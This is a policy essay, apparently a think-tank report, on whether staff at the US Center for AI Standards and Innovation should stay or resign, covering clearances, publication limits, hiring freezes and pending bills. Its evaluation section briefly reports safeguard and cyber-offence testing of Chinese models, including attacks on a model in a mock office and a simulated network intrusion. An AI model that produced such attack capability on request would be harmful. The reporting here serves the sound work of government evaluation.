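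On his first day back in office, Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of his former national security adviser John Bolton and of the former intelligence officials who signed a 2020 letter about Hunter Biden's laptop. In April 2025 he signed a memorandum ordering the same for Chris Krebs, the former director of CISA, whom he had dismissed in November 2020 after Krebs defended the security of that year's election. In the memorandum, Trump accused Krebs of censoring conservative views and also suspended clearances at organisations associated with him, including his employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne. Krebs resigned from the company a week later. An AI company that relies on government contracts might now hesitate to hire a former official who publicly criticises the administration.

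Officials who stay in government can lose their clearances too. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, accusing them of politicising or leaking intelligence. One was Vinh Nguyen, a senior data scientist at the NSA who worked on AI. The revocation was worse for him than for most retired officials, because he needed a clearance to do his job.

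Courts have traditionally declined to review clearance decisions. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance. Some judges have since intervened when a decision appeared retaliatory. In May 2025, Judge Beryl Howell struck down an order against the law firm Perkins Coie that, among other things, suspended its lawyers' clearances. In December 2025, Judge Amir Ali issued a preliminary injunction against revoking the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, but left agencies free to review it through their ordinary procedures.

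Both rulings came from trial courts, which higher courts can reverse, and both concerned lawyers whom the administration had penalised for their clients or cases. A former AI official who lost a clearance after criticising government policy could make a similar free-speech argument, but could not be confident of winning.

The published lists name about a hundred people, out of a cleared workforce of several million. Most had held senior posts or were connected to a political dispute about Trump. The risk to a little-known tester is therefore small, though it probably rises if the tester publicly criticizes the administration. A later president could cancel the orders at once, but affected people who had been out of cleared work for more than two years might still need new investigations.

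### Whether clearances are the bottleneck

If a new administration began the paperwork on 20 January 2029 for a former tester whose Top Secret clearance had lapsed, the clearance would be granted in mid-June at the processing speed projected for spring 2026. Someone with current eligibility could have access within days. The lapse would therefore delay access by about five months, or much longer if the government again had a backlog like the one in 2018.

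A new administration can shorten that wait. A 2004 law lets each major party's presidential candidate request clearances before the election for people who may join the transition team, so a few former testers could have theirs by inauguration day. A new president could also order immediate interim clearances for a few AI testers after taking office. Trump did this on 20 January 2025 for incoming White House staff chosen by his counsel, with clearances up to Top Secret that could last up to six months.

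The tester could also do much useful work while waiting for a clearance, because the Center's mandate covers unclassified evaluations. Clearances would delay the first usable evaluation only if the new government's most urgent question were about nuclear weapons or advanced state hacking. Even then, cleared experts at the NNSA and the NSA could begin the work, though they might lack the skill to draw out a model's full ability.

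The strongest argument for the opposite view is that the government has been moving decisions about AI into classified settings, as with the NSA's secret benchmark for frontier models. If this continues, testers without clearances, even those from independent evaluators with excellent current skills, could produce good results and still be unable to see the benchmark or attend the meetings where officials discuss it.

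A rebuilt office would need only some testers with clearances, to work with the weapons and intelligence agencies, while the others ran unclassified tests. For officials at the Center who hold clearances in December 2026, keeping them current is worth some trouble. Staying until the summer of 2027 or taking a cleared job within two years of leaving would be enough. For officials without a clearance, the delay in getting one is a weak reason to stay.

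## What officials who stay can preserve

An official who stays at the Center keeps a government post, any clearance they hold and the use of the Center's agreements with AI companies. They also keep their testing skills, as long as the administration lets them continue testing. It did in 2025 and 2026, but it restricted what the Center could publish and made its main decisions about frontier models largely without the staff.

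### Testing continued

By May 2026 the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that staff could measure the models' full capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the Center since 2024, renegotiated their agreements to fit the administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May, so all five major American developers were taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

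The Center published only a few of its results, mostly on Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In November it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and rated it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Center tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

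A report on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, explains the Center's method in detail. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The Center's staff ran GLM-5.2 on rented cloud servers, and first repeated two of Z.ai's own tests to check that they had set it up correctly. They combined the results of their ability tests on a single scale using item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. On this scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

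CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar in general ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cyber ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but closer to the older Opus 4.5 on longer attacks.

Z.ai had claimed that its model was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, and the Center's staff tested this themselves. They compared the models on a public set of software problems and on PortBench, a test they had written and kept private so that no developer could train on it. They also ran ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. The scores are percentages.

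| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public, software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (private, software) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (public, cyber) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 was further behind on the private software test than on the public one, and on the private test it was significantly weaker even than Opus 4.6. To draw out the model's full ability on the mathematics tests, the Center's staff used a prompt from Z.ai, having found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. Judgements of this kind are the hardest to pass on in writing, and the staff were still making them in the summer of 2026.

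The Center's staff were also testing safeguards. In their mock office, none of the publicly known attacks they tried turned GLM-5.2 against its user. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests. But when the staff gave it ten tasks that involved writing attack code, it never refused.

In July the Center and AISI jointly tested Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, and published results a week after the model's release. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected companies.

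The Center could do this work because enough of its experts, including Paul Christiano, had stayed. In July 2026 Transformer wrote that the office was widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington. AP has since reported departures.

### What the administration stopped

In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the Center to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out Trump's order of 2 June. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes a dispute over who should evaluate models. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more. Some of their colleagues complained that the order gave a new group work that the Center was already doing, while David Sacks and other advisers warned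 that overzealous testing by anyone could slow the release of new models. The White House had already made the Center take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the White House's science policy director on 26 June. Budd (2026) welcomed the NSA's part in testing but asked them to let the Center publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help American researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models, both aims the administration shares.

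The Center kept publishing after the order. It released its GLM-5.2 report on 17 July (CAISI, 2026) and its first results on Kimi K3 six days later. But the GLM-5.2 report has no section on Chinese propaganda or censorship, although Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the Center to study both and publish as appropriate. On 13 August Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick about the omission. Khanna (2026) asked why the administration had blocked reports and whether the Center would test future Chinese models for propaganda.

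AP wrote in early November that the Center had stopped publishing its research. Later that month, the Center invited public comment on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The Center can evidently still publish some guidance on methods.

Even before the June order, the Center seems not to have published full assessments of American models. NIST's list of the office's output up to May 2026 includes joint tests with the UK's AISI of models before release, but these date from when the office was called the AI Safety Institute. The later model evaluations on the list are of DeepSeek's models.

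### Decisions made without the Center

The Center's staff had little effect on the 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Chris Fall, then the Center's director, received a briefing on what the model could do and held technical meetings with Anthropic. But according to Transformer, Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles were the ones who pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company to restore access. The restrictions lasted nearly three weeks. Transformer also found that the Center was only peripherally involved when the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it.

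In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. The White House named the Commerce Department as a participant, but NDTV described the Center as "notably absent". This is weaker evidence that the administration was sidelining the Center, because handling vulnerability reports is closer to CISA's ordinary work than to model testing. The same is true of a joint statement in December on what frontier models can do against encryption. Cairncross's office, the NSA and CISA issued it without the Center, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

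The administration's plans for testing leave the Center's future role unclear. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials have said the Center has a part in it, but outsiders could not judge how large. Under a separate accord Trump signed with AI companies in September, the companies are to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An independent committee is then to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026).

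### Reporting to the White House

Two former officials told AP that the Center now reports informally to a White House office. Critics told AP that the White House might politicise the Center's decisions and that the Center's findings might be altered or muted to suit the AI industry. Others thought working closer to the president could bring the Center more prominence and perhaps more money.

It is reasonable to hope that a link to the White House would make the Center more prominent, since AISI seems to owe some of its influence to its link with the prime minister. There is less reason to expect more money, because Congress sets the budget, though White House support would help the Center ask for more.

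An informal arrangement also leaves unclear who may change a finding and whether anyone must record the change. A later government would gain testers who know how to be useful to decision-makers if the staff brief the White House and keep their own results intact, but it would inherit unreliable files if officials rewrite those results.

### Whether unpublished work keeps skills alive

The Center gets most of its practice from work it never publishes, and it kept testing internally after the June order. America's nuclear weapons designers also worked in secret, and their judgement suffered when the tests stopped.

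Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. When the Center and AISI both published evaluations of GLM-5.2, readers had more reason to trust both sets of results. If a finding about an American model is unpublished, the main outside check comes from the company that made the model, which may prefer a reassuring answer. The Center can partly make up for this by exchanging results with AISI and by asking experts from other agencies on its TRAINS Taskforce to review them.

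The GLM-5.2 report lists the settings, prompts and safeguards that the testers used. The testers could write up their unpublished evaluations in the same detail for a successor, without breaking a publication ban.

None of this preserves expertise in tests that the Center stops running. Khanna's letter leaves open whether the staff still privately test Chinese models for propaganda. If they don't, a later government would have to relearn how to run those tests or find the expertise elsewhere.

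### How officials work for leaders they disagree with

Staff may also lose the will to keep learning when their leaders ignore them. The political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty built a mathematical model of this problem in *Slackers and Zealots* (2007). In their model, becoming an expert takes effort, and the knowledge is worth little to other employers. Only officials who care about policy will make the effort, and they will do so if they expect to keep their jobs and have some say in decisions. A legislature that wants experts therefore has to give some freedom to officials with strong views, and accept that they will sometimes make decisions it would not have made.

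The model predicts trouble for the Center, whose staff have lost most of their influence. But one of the model's assumptions does not hold for them, because AI companies pay well for people who can test AI systems. Testers therefore have a career reason to keep up their skills even if nobody in the White House reads their results, though the same demand makes it easier for them to leave.

In *Politicization and Expertise* (2019), Mark Richardson analysed 2014 survey responses from more than 3,000 federal executives. Career officials who disagreed with political appointees were more likely to plan to leave, and invested less in expertise, where those appointees had tightened their control over policy. The survey can't fully separate cause from effect, since unhappy officials may also describe their agencies as more politicised. But it suggests that being shut out of decisions does more damage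 when staff also disagree with the policy, as some at the Center probably do.

Studies of who leaves appear to conflict. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021), by Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis, used federal personnel records from 1988 to 2011. It found that senior career officials left at higher rates after presidential elections, especially at the start of a term and in agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's. It also found signs that more junior managers stayed longer, hoping to be promoted into the vacancies.

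Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu found no such cycle in the civil service as a whole. For *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), they matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to see whether each official belonged to the president's party. Political appointees came and went with the president, but career officials of the other party mostly stayed.

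The two results can both be true if most career staff stay and some of the most senior leave. Those departures might do little harm in a large department, but the Center is small enough that losing three or four senior testers could remove most of its experience in one field, such as biology.

Spenkuch and colleagues also measured how well officials worked under a president of the other party. They compared the same procurement officers, who manage government contracts, before and after the presidency changed hands, so the result can't be explained by one party having better officers. When officers were politically at odds with the president, cost overruns on their contracts were 8 percent higher than the average overrun. If the average overrun were 10 percent of a contract's value, theirs would be 10.8 percent. The researchers attribute the difference to lower morale.

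Officials keep most of their usefulness despite this modest loss. But a drop in effort could matter more in AI testing than in procurement, because it would be harder to see. Cost overruns show up in the accounts, but no one can tell from a low score alone whether the tester gave up too early. An office with low morale should therefore have a second person try to get a higher score whenever a result is reassuring.

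The procurement study uses party to measure disagreement with the president, but a tester at the Center might share the president's party and still object to the new mission. Its data end in 2019, and the turnover data end in 2011, both before the mass departures of 2025. Before those departures, career officials had more reason to expect they could wait out a president they disagreed with.

### Whether staying lends credibility to a weakened office

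Some people would object that skilled staff do harm by staying, because their reputation makes government testing look stronger than it is. A reader of the careful report on GLM-5.2 may assume that equally careful tests decide what happens to American models. The selection of published reports can also mislead, even if each report is accurate. The Center's recent public evaluations find Chinese models weaker than American ones, and it has published no comparable reports on the weaknesses of American models. On this view, the public would at least learn from a group resignation that the checks are weak.

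The harm would be greatest if the administration used the Center's name to vouch for a model that the staff had doubts about. AP reported fears that someone might alter findings, but no case of this happening. So far the White House has mostly made decisions without mentioning the Center, which limits how much credibility the staff can be lending the administration.

Those who defend staying can also point out that Trump won an election and is entitled to set the Center's priorities. Career officials owe him honest advice and competent work, including on lawful policies they think are mistaken. If they used the Center as a place to wait for a different president, Trump would have good reason to replace them, and the next president, of either party, would have reason to suspect them too.

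Some evidence suggests that serving both administrations has earned the staff trust. Budd, a Republican, called the team a trusted resource for American AI companies, and Khanna, a Democrat, wanted it to have stable leadership and publish more. OpenAI lobbied in June to preserve the Center's role, and its head of global affairs praised the office's ability to run sophisticated tests. A new president can more easily keep a team that has supporters in both parties and in industry than recruit one again.

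The case for staying covers lawful work done honestly. It does not require testers to sign findings they believe are false or present partial results as complete. Staff can record their disagreements in the file, answer Congress truthfully, and refuse to sign altered results. If their leaders began to insist on altering results, staying would damage the records and reputation that a later government would need, and the case for leaving would become much stronger.

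## Who fills the post when an official resigns

An official who stays at the Center keeps useful expertise in government, but some might remain even if the official resigned. If the Center quickly hired someone just as good, a later government would lose little. It would lose much more if the post stayed empty or went to someone who wanted to end the testing.

### The replaceability argument

A person's replaceability is how much of their contribution someone else would make if that person did not hold the post. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher MacAskill (2013) imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned this one down, the charity would hire the next-best applicant, who might save nine. Sophie saves one extra life a week by taking the job.

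MacAskill used the argument to show that many graduates would do more good by taking a well-paid job and giving away much of the salary. He conservatively guessed that half the benefit of a typical graduate's charity work would happen without them.

80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that MacAskill co-founded, promoted this argument in its early days and later played it down. Its 2015 article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* gives three reasons. The employer may find nobody else suitable at the same salary and leave the post empty. The best candidate may be much better than the next. The person who would have taken the job is also free to do something else, perhaps equally valuable. 80,000 Hours apologised for its earlier simple version of the argument, which it feared had put people off jobs where they would have done a lot of good.

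Todd (2012) had already examined the third point in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*. A replacement usually leaves another job, which someone else then fills, so one decision sets off a chain of moves. Suppose an official left the Center for METR, and a METR researcher took the official's old post. The country would have about as much testing skill as before, although the new official might need a clearance and time to learn the job.

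Sophie's case differs from a resignation because her charity already has other applicants when she makes her choice. When an official resigns, the Center has to start looking for a replacement, and it may not have permission to hire.

### Putting numbers on the choice

The argument, with the possibility of an empty post included, gives a simple formula:

Value of staying = V(you) − [p × V(successor) + (1 − p) × V(empty post)]

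V(you) is the value of the official's work in the post, V(successor) is the value of the next person's, and p is the chance that the Center fills the post. V(empty post) is the value of whatever still gets done when nobody holds the job, usually because colleagues cover part of it.

The official then subtracts the value of the work they would do outside, adjusted in the same way. If METR would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good, the official counts only the difference between their own work and that person's.

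The table applies the formula to a junior evaluator and a director. The points stand for how much testing capacity a new administration would inherit in January 2029, and all the numbers are invented.

| | Junior evaluator | Director |
|---|---|---|
| V(you) | 50 | 100 |
| V(successor) | 40 | 80 |
| V(empty post) | 5 | 40 |
| p | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Expected value of the post without them | 33 | 60 |
| Value of staying | 17 | 40 |
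| Value of outside work | 25 | 65 |
| Better choice | Leave, by 8 points | Leave, by 25 points |

Whether the junior evaluator does more good by staying depends on p, the chance of a replacement. If a hiring limit cuts p from 80 percent to 25 percent, the expected value of the post without them falls to about 14 points. Staying is then worth about 36 points, more than the outside job. The two choices are equal when p is about 57 percent.

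The director's choice depends less on p, because an acting head would keep much of the office going. Even if nobody ever filled the post, staying would be worth 60 points, still less than the outside work. Who the successor would be matters more. If the likely successor would cancel the agreements with AI companies and drive out the testers, scoring minus 60, staying would be worth 110 points. With p at 0.5, staying is the better choice if the successor's expected score is below 30.

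A hiring freeze can therefore give the junior evaluator a stronger reason to stay, because nobody would take over the work. A director who fears a hostile successor would have less reason to stay, because an empty post would do less damage than that successor.

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and an official who wants to leave can easily pick numbers that justify leaving. As a more practical check, 80,000 Hours suggests asking the employer what it would do without you. At the Center, an evaluator could ask whether managers already have approval to refill the post and whether anyone suitable has applied.

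### Hiring limits in 2025 and 2026

A federal agency can usually replace someone who resigns if it has the money. But on 20 January 2025, Trump froze civilian hiring across the executive branch, and agencies could not fill vacant posts or create new ones without an exemption.

On 11 February 2025, President Trump told agencies to plan for a limit of one new hire for every four people who left. He extended the federal hiring freeze twice, then replaced it on 15 October with a more permanent system. Each agency must now draw up an annual staffing plan, and a committee of its senior leaders must approve new hires.

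Under the one-in-four limit, p would average 25 percent across an agency. It could be much higher or lower for a particular post, because the agency chooses which posts to fill. If NIST lost forty people, it could hire ten, and it might place several of them at the Center, or none.

It is unclear whether the Center was exempt. The freeze did not cover national security posts, and the February order let agency heads exempt posts they considered necessary for national security. Lutnick could reasonably have exempted the people who test whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

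*NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reported in March on a NIST notice dated 19 December, about two months after the October order. The Center was expanding to carry out 17 tasks from Trump's AI Action Plan, and was looking for software engineers, AI researchers, and experts in cybersecurity and biology to work in Washington or San Francisco.

The notice does not prove that the Center had an exemption, because a hiring committee could have approved the posts. The Center also invited people to express interest through an online form, which is a weaker commitment than advertising funded vacancies. Besides hiring federal staff, it was willing to take guest researchers and work with nonprofits, so it could replace some of a departing tester's work without filling the post. Still, an office that was actively recruiting probably had a better chance of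 replacing a technical expert than the general hiring limits imply.

Cuts can also remove the post itself. In a formal federal layoff, the agency abolishes positions, and a later government has to re-create and fund them before it can hire anyone. At CISA, nearly 1,000 employees had been fired, sidelined or pushed out since Trump took office, according to House Democrats cited in MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Palantir’s LoSapio to Lead CISA*. That total doesn't show how many posts were permanently eliminated. The Center does not appear to have had layoffs on anything like this scale.

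### The director's post

The Center's top post became vacant twice in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, who had previously worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him a week after news of the removal broke, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

Fall was already at the Commerce Department, advising its deputy secretary, and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). This time the department had no permanent successor ready, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director. Raman was also new to NIST, which had announced his confirmation only two weeks earlier (NIST, 2026). He was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University.

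Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks. The office still had none when AP reported on it on 8 November, nearly 16 weeks after Fall's resignation became public. By then, the vacancy had lasted longer than Fall's time in the job.

Hiring limits probably do not explain the vacancy, since Raman was already considering candidates in July. The department was not waiting for the Senate either, because the Senate does not vote on the Center's director. The Senate did contribute to a longer vacancy at CISA, which has had no confirmed director since January 2025. According to MeriTalk, one senator reportedly blocked an earlier nominee over a cancelled Coast Guard contract with a shipyard in his state, a dispute unrelated to CISA's work.

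Under Raman, the Center kept issuing some test results and guidance, so the value of the empty post in the formula was well above zero. But Raman also runs the rest of NIST, so he has less time than a full-time director to argue for the Center in Washington. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because the Center had little influence over decisions about frontier models even when Fall was there.

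Fall's case also shows a weakness in the formula, which assumes that officials can stay as long as they like. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that his appointment was temporary. The department had reason to make the departure look orderly, but if the account is right, Fall could not have protected the office until 2029 by refusing to resign. A director who expects to be replaced within months should count only the value of staying for those months.

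Fall also found outside work that may be useful. In October, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2026), a Washington think tank, announced that he had joined as a vice president in its economic security and technology department.

### When the successor opposes the work

In Sophie's case, the replacement does the same job slightly less well. MacAskill also discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which George, who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job at a factory that makes them. If he refuses, the factory will hire someone who will pursue the work with far greater zeal.

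If only consequences count, George should take the job. Williams thought George had a strong ethical reason to refuse, because the work went against his deepest commitments. MacAskill accepts this for the sake of argument, but adds that a commitment based on a mistake gives no such reason. For example, someone concerned about the climate might refuse to work for an oil company without noticing that they could do more for the climate by taking the job and giving away the salary.

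A tester at the Center who dislikes the administration could ask a similar question. If their deeper commitment is to competent testing, honest work in a weakened office may serve it better than resigning. But 80,000 Hours warns against doing harm on the grounds that someone else would do it anyway. A tester who signs a false result is still responsible for it, even if a successor would have signed it too.

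A hostile successor is most dangerous in a senior post, because a director can decide which tests to run and which staff to promote. An evaluator's successor would have much less power to dismantle the office. The freeze offered little protection against a hostile director, since it let the administration keep making political appointments. So far, there has been little sign of hostile successors at the Center. Fall was an experienced science official, and Raman came from a university. The department's bigger problem has been finding a permanent director.

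Officials who stay mainly to keep someone worse out also have to consider how the job might change them. MacAskill discusses burnout and the risk of gradually adopting colleagues' values as objections to taking a job one disapproves of. Either would lower V(you) over time. If a tired official stopped trying to get the best performance out of models, an enthusiastic newcomer might do better, and the value of staying could become negative.

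### When several colleagues leave together

The formula treats each resignation separately, but officials sometimes leave in groups, as 21 employees of the US Digital Service did in February 2025. A group departure can do more damage than the same number of people leaving one at a time, because colleagues normally cover for each other.

In an invented team of two biologists, each does work worth 50 points. If one leaves, the other covers 20 points' worth of the missing work, so the office loses 30. If both leave, nobody is left to cover, so the office loses all 100 points, more than the 60 expected from doubling the loss from one departure. The second departure loses the office 70 points, more than twice as much as the first.

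When colleagues leave together, their replacements also have no one to train them. A new biologist could learn the Center's methods from a remaining colleague, but would have only the files if both biologists had left. Under a limit of one hire for every four departures, the Center might not get even one replacement. For these reasons, we can expect joint departures to do extra damage, though we don't know how much. Staff can reduce it by spacing out their departures so that someone in each specialty stays long enough to train a successor.

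Moving to the same employer may offset some of the loss when a group of officials resigns. The group can keep its shared habits and continue working as a team, which might make it more useful to a later administration than the same people scattered across several companies.

Officials can also leave the Center without leaving the government. In October 2026, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the Center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said the move was necessary because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

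Moving the three officials elsewhere in government would hurt the Center less than their resignations, because the government would keep their skills and they could probably still advise former colleagues. But their new positions would depend heavily on a few political appointees. Within six weeks of the report, the White House replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

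## Laws and budgets that decide whether the office survives

No act of Congress requires the Commerce Department to have an office like the Center. Lutnick renamed it by announcement, and a commerce secretary could close it almost as easily. A tester who had stayed for three years to keep the work going could then lose the job and the use of the company agreements within months.

### What it takes to close an office

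The executive branch can close an office that exists only by its own decision. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that courts could not review the Indian Health Service's decision to end a programme for disabled Native American children. The court reasoned that Congress had given the agency a lump sum without requiring it to spend any of the money on that programme. Annual spending acts have long required the Commerce Department to notify the appropriations committees 15 days before it eliminates a programme or relocates an office, but the committees have no formal veto.

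If Congress writes an office into statute, only another law can abolish it, but the administration can still leave it with few staff and little to do. Congress gave the US Agency for International Development a basis in law in 1998, and in 2025 the Trump administration cancelled most of its programmes and dismissed nearly all its staff. A later president could revive a statutory office without waiting for Congress to recreate it, but would have to recruit staff again.

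A line in the budget protects the work more directly, though Congress has to renew it every year. The Center's current appropriation is for "up to" $10 million, so the department could spend less without violating it. Changing the wording to "not less than $10 million" would set a minimum.

Even a funding minimum depends on the president's willingness to spend. Under a 1974 law, he can ask Congress to cancel funding and can withhold it for 45 days while Congress considers the request. In August 2025 Trump made such a request so late in the fiscal year that about $4 billion in foreign aid was due to expire before the 45 days were up. GAO regards this as illegal, but the Supreme Court let him withhold the money while the case continued.

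NIST's leaders also have a lot of freedom to enlarge or shrink the Center. IFP estimates that they can move about 70 percent of the $1.1 billion account that pays for NIST's laboratories. A friendly administration could use that money to expand the Center in its first weeks, before Congress passed anything.

### The bills before Congress

Members of both parties have proposed bills that would write the Center into law. The bills authorise funding up to a set amount, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

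| Proposal | Sponsors | Authorised for the Center | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Obernolte (R), with support from both parties | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | House Science Committee approved it in June 2026 |
| Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026 (S. 3952) | Young and Blackburn (R), Cantwell and Hickenlooper (D) | No sum in the section that creates the Center | Introduced in February 2026 and sent to the Senate Commerce Committee |
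| Great American AI Act | Obernolte and Houchin (R), Trahan (D) | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | Discussion draft of June 2026, since split into separate bills |

The AI Security and Innovation Act has made the most progress. The House Science Committee advanced it unanimously, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the office again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would also order a study of whether to give the office more powers and move it out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into its own agency within the department.

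The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte of California, called its $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million and then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew the right amount. Transformer attributes the low figure to a House procedural rule that capped what the bill could authorise at $20 million. That is less than the $27 million the administration requested for 2027 and the $26 million a year that IFP thinks the Center needs for basic evaluations and standards. IFP estimates that everything Trump's AI Action Plan assigns to the Center would cost $84 million.

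The U.S. Senate's bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), describes the office's work in more detail. It would order NIST to establish the Center within 90 days, with functions that include assessing AI systems and studying safeguards against using them to make biological and nuclear weapons. NIST and the Energy Department would also set up a joint testing programme, which could use classified facilities at the national laboratories. An earlier version of the bill cleared the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024.

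Under this bill, however, the Center's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices". It would assess models using public information or whatever companies chose to provide. NIST would gain no new enforcement powers, and the section creating the Center does not require it to publish its assessments of particular models. A hostile director could probably satisfy the law by issuing guidelines and running a few shallow tests.

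A confidentiality clause in the U.S. Senate text could matter if the White House keeps drawing the Center closer. It restricts access to a company's confidential material to that company and the Center, although NIST could share combined data that doesn't identify anyone. Companies might then trust the Center with more material, and White House officials would have a harder time asking for the raw results. Read strictly, the clause could also stop the Center's testers from showing a worrying result to weapons experts at the Energy Department, so the drafters would need to add an exception for joint tests.

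The Great American AI Act would give the Center the most money and the widest role. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* lists evaluating AI systems and monitoring progress in the field among the Center's tasks. According to Transformer, one section would move the Center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, where it would license the private organisations that audit frontier models. Most Democrats disliked the draft's preemption of state AI laws, and the sponsors split the draft so that each part could go to the committee responsible for its subject.

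Two of the proposals deal with hiring authority, which could speed up the office's restoration more than a larger budget would. Federal agencies normally hire through a slow competitive process and pay on a fixed scale, but a special authority for "critical technical experts" lets NIST recruit a limited number of people faster and pay them more. The Senate bill would expand this kind of authority and require audits of temporary fellows, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The House bill caps the number of experts the Center could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap, then withdrew that amendment too. A higher limit would help a new administration that wanted to bring back a dozen former testers in early 2029.

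The White House supports putting the Center into law, at least in principle. In January 2026, science policy director Michael Kratsios called it an "important part of the larger AI agenda" but also wanted it to concentrate on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that in July he told Obernolte the Center could "certainly benefit from more resources", and this time he talked about recruiting talented people for "tours of duty" to test models. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, had said at the bill's committee session that she would have voted for the $100 million.

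There is broad agreement that the office should exist, but less on whether it should mainly write standards or test models. A law that established only the standards work would do little for a government that wanted models tested.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the House bills that came out of the Great American AI Act had reached the floor by 17 September, when Obernolte said they could be combined for a vote in December. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Obernolte will then be in the minority. Representative Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote the draft with him, is already rewriting its frontier safety provisions and may go ahead without him.

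### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed even though it had a secure place in law. Congress created it by statute in 1972 to advise members on science and technology, under a board divided equally between the parties. By the early 1990s, OTA had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million a year. It produced some 750 reports over its lifetime.

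Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending. Critics complained that OTA's reports took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere, and some conservatives thought it leaned towards the Democrats. The House narrowly voted to save it, but the final spending bill provided money only to shut it down. OTA closed on 29 September 1995.

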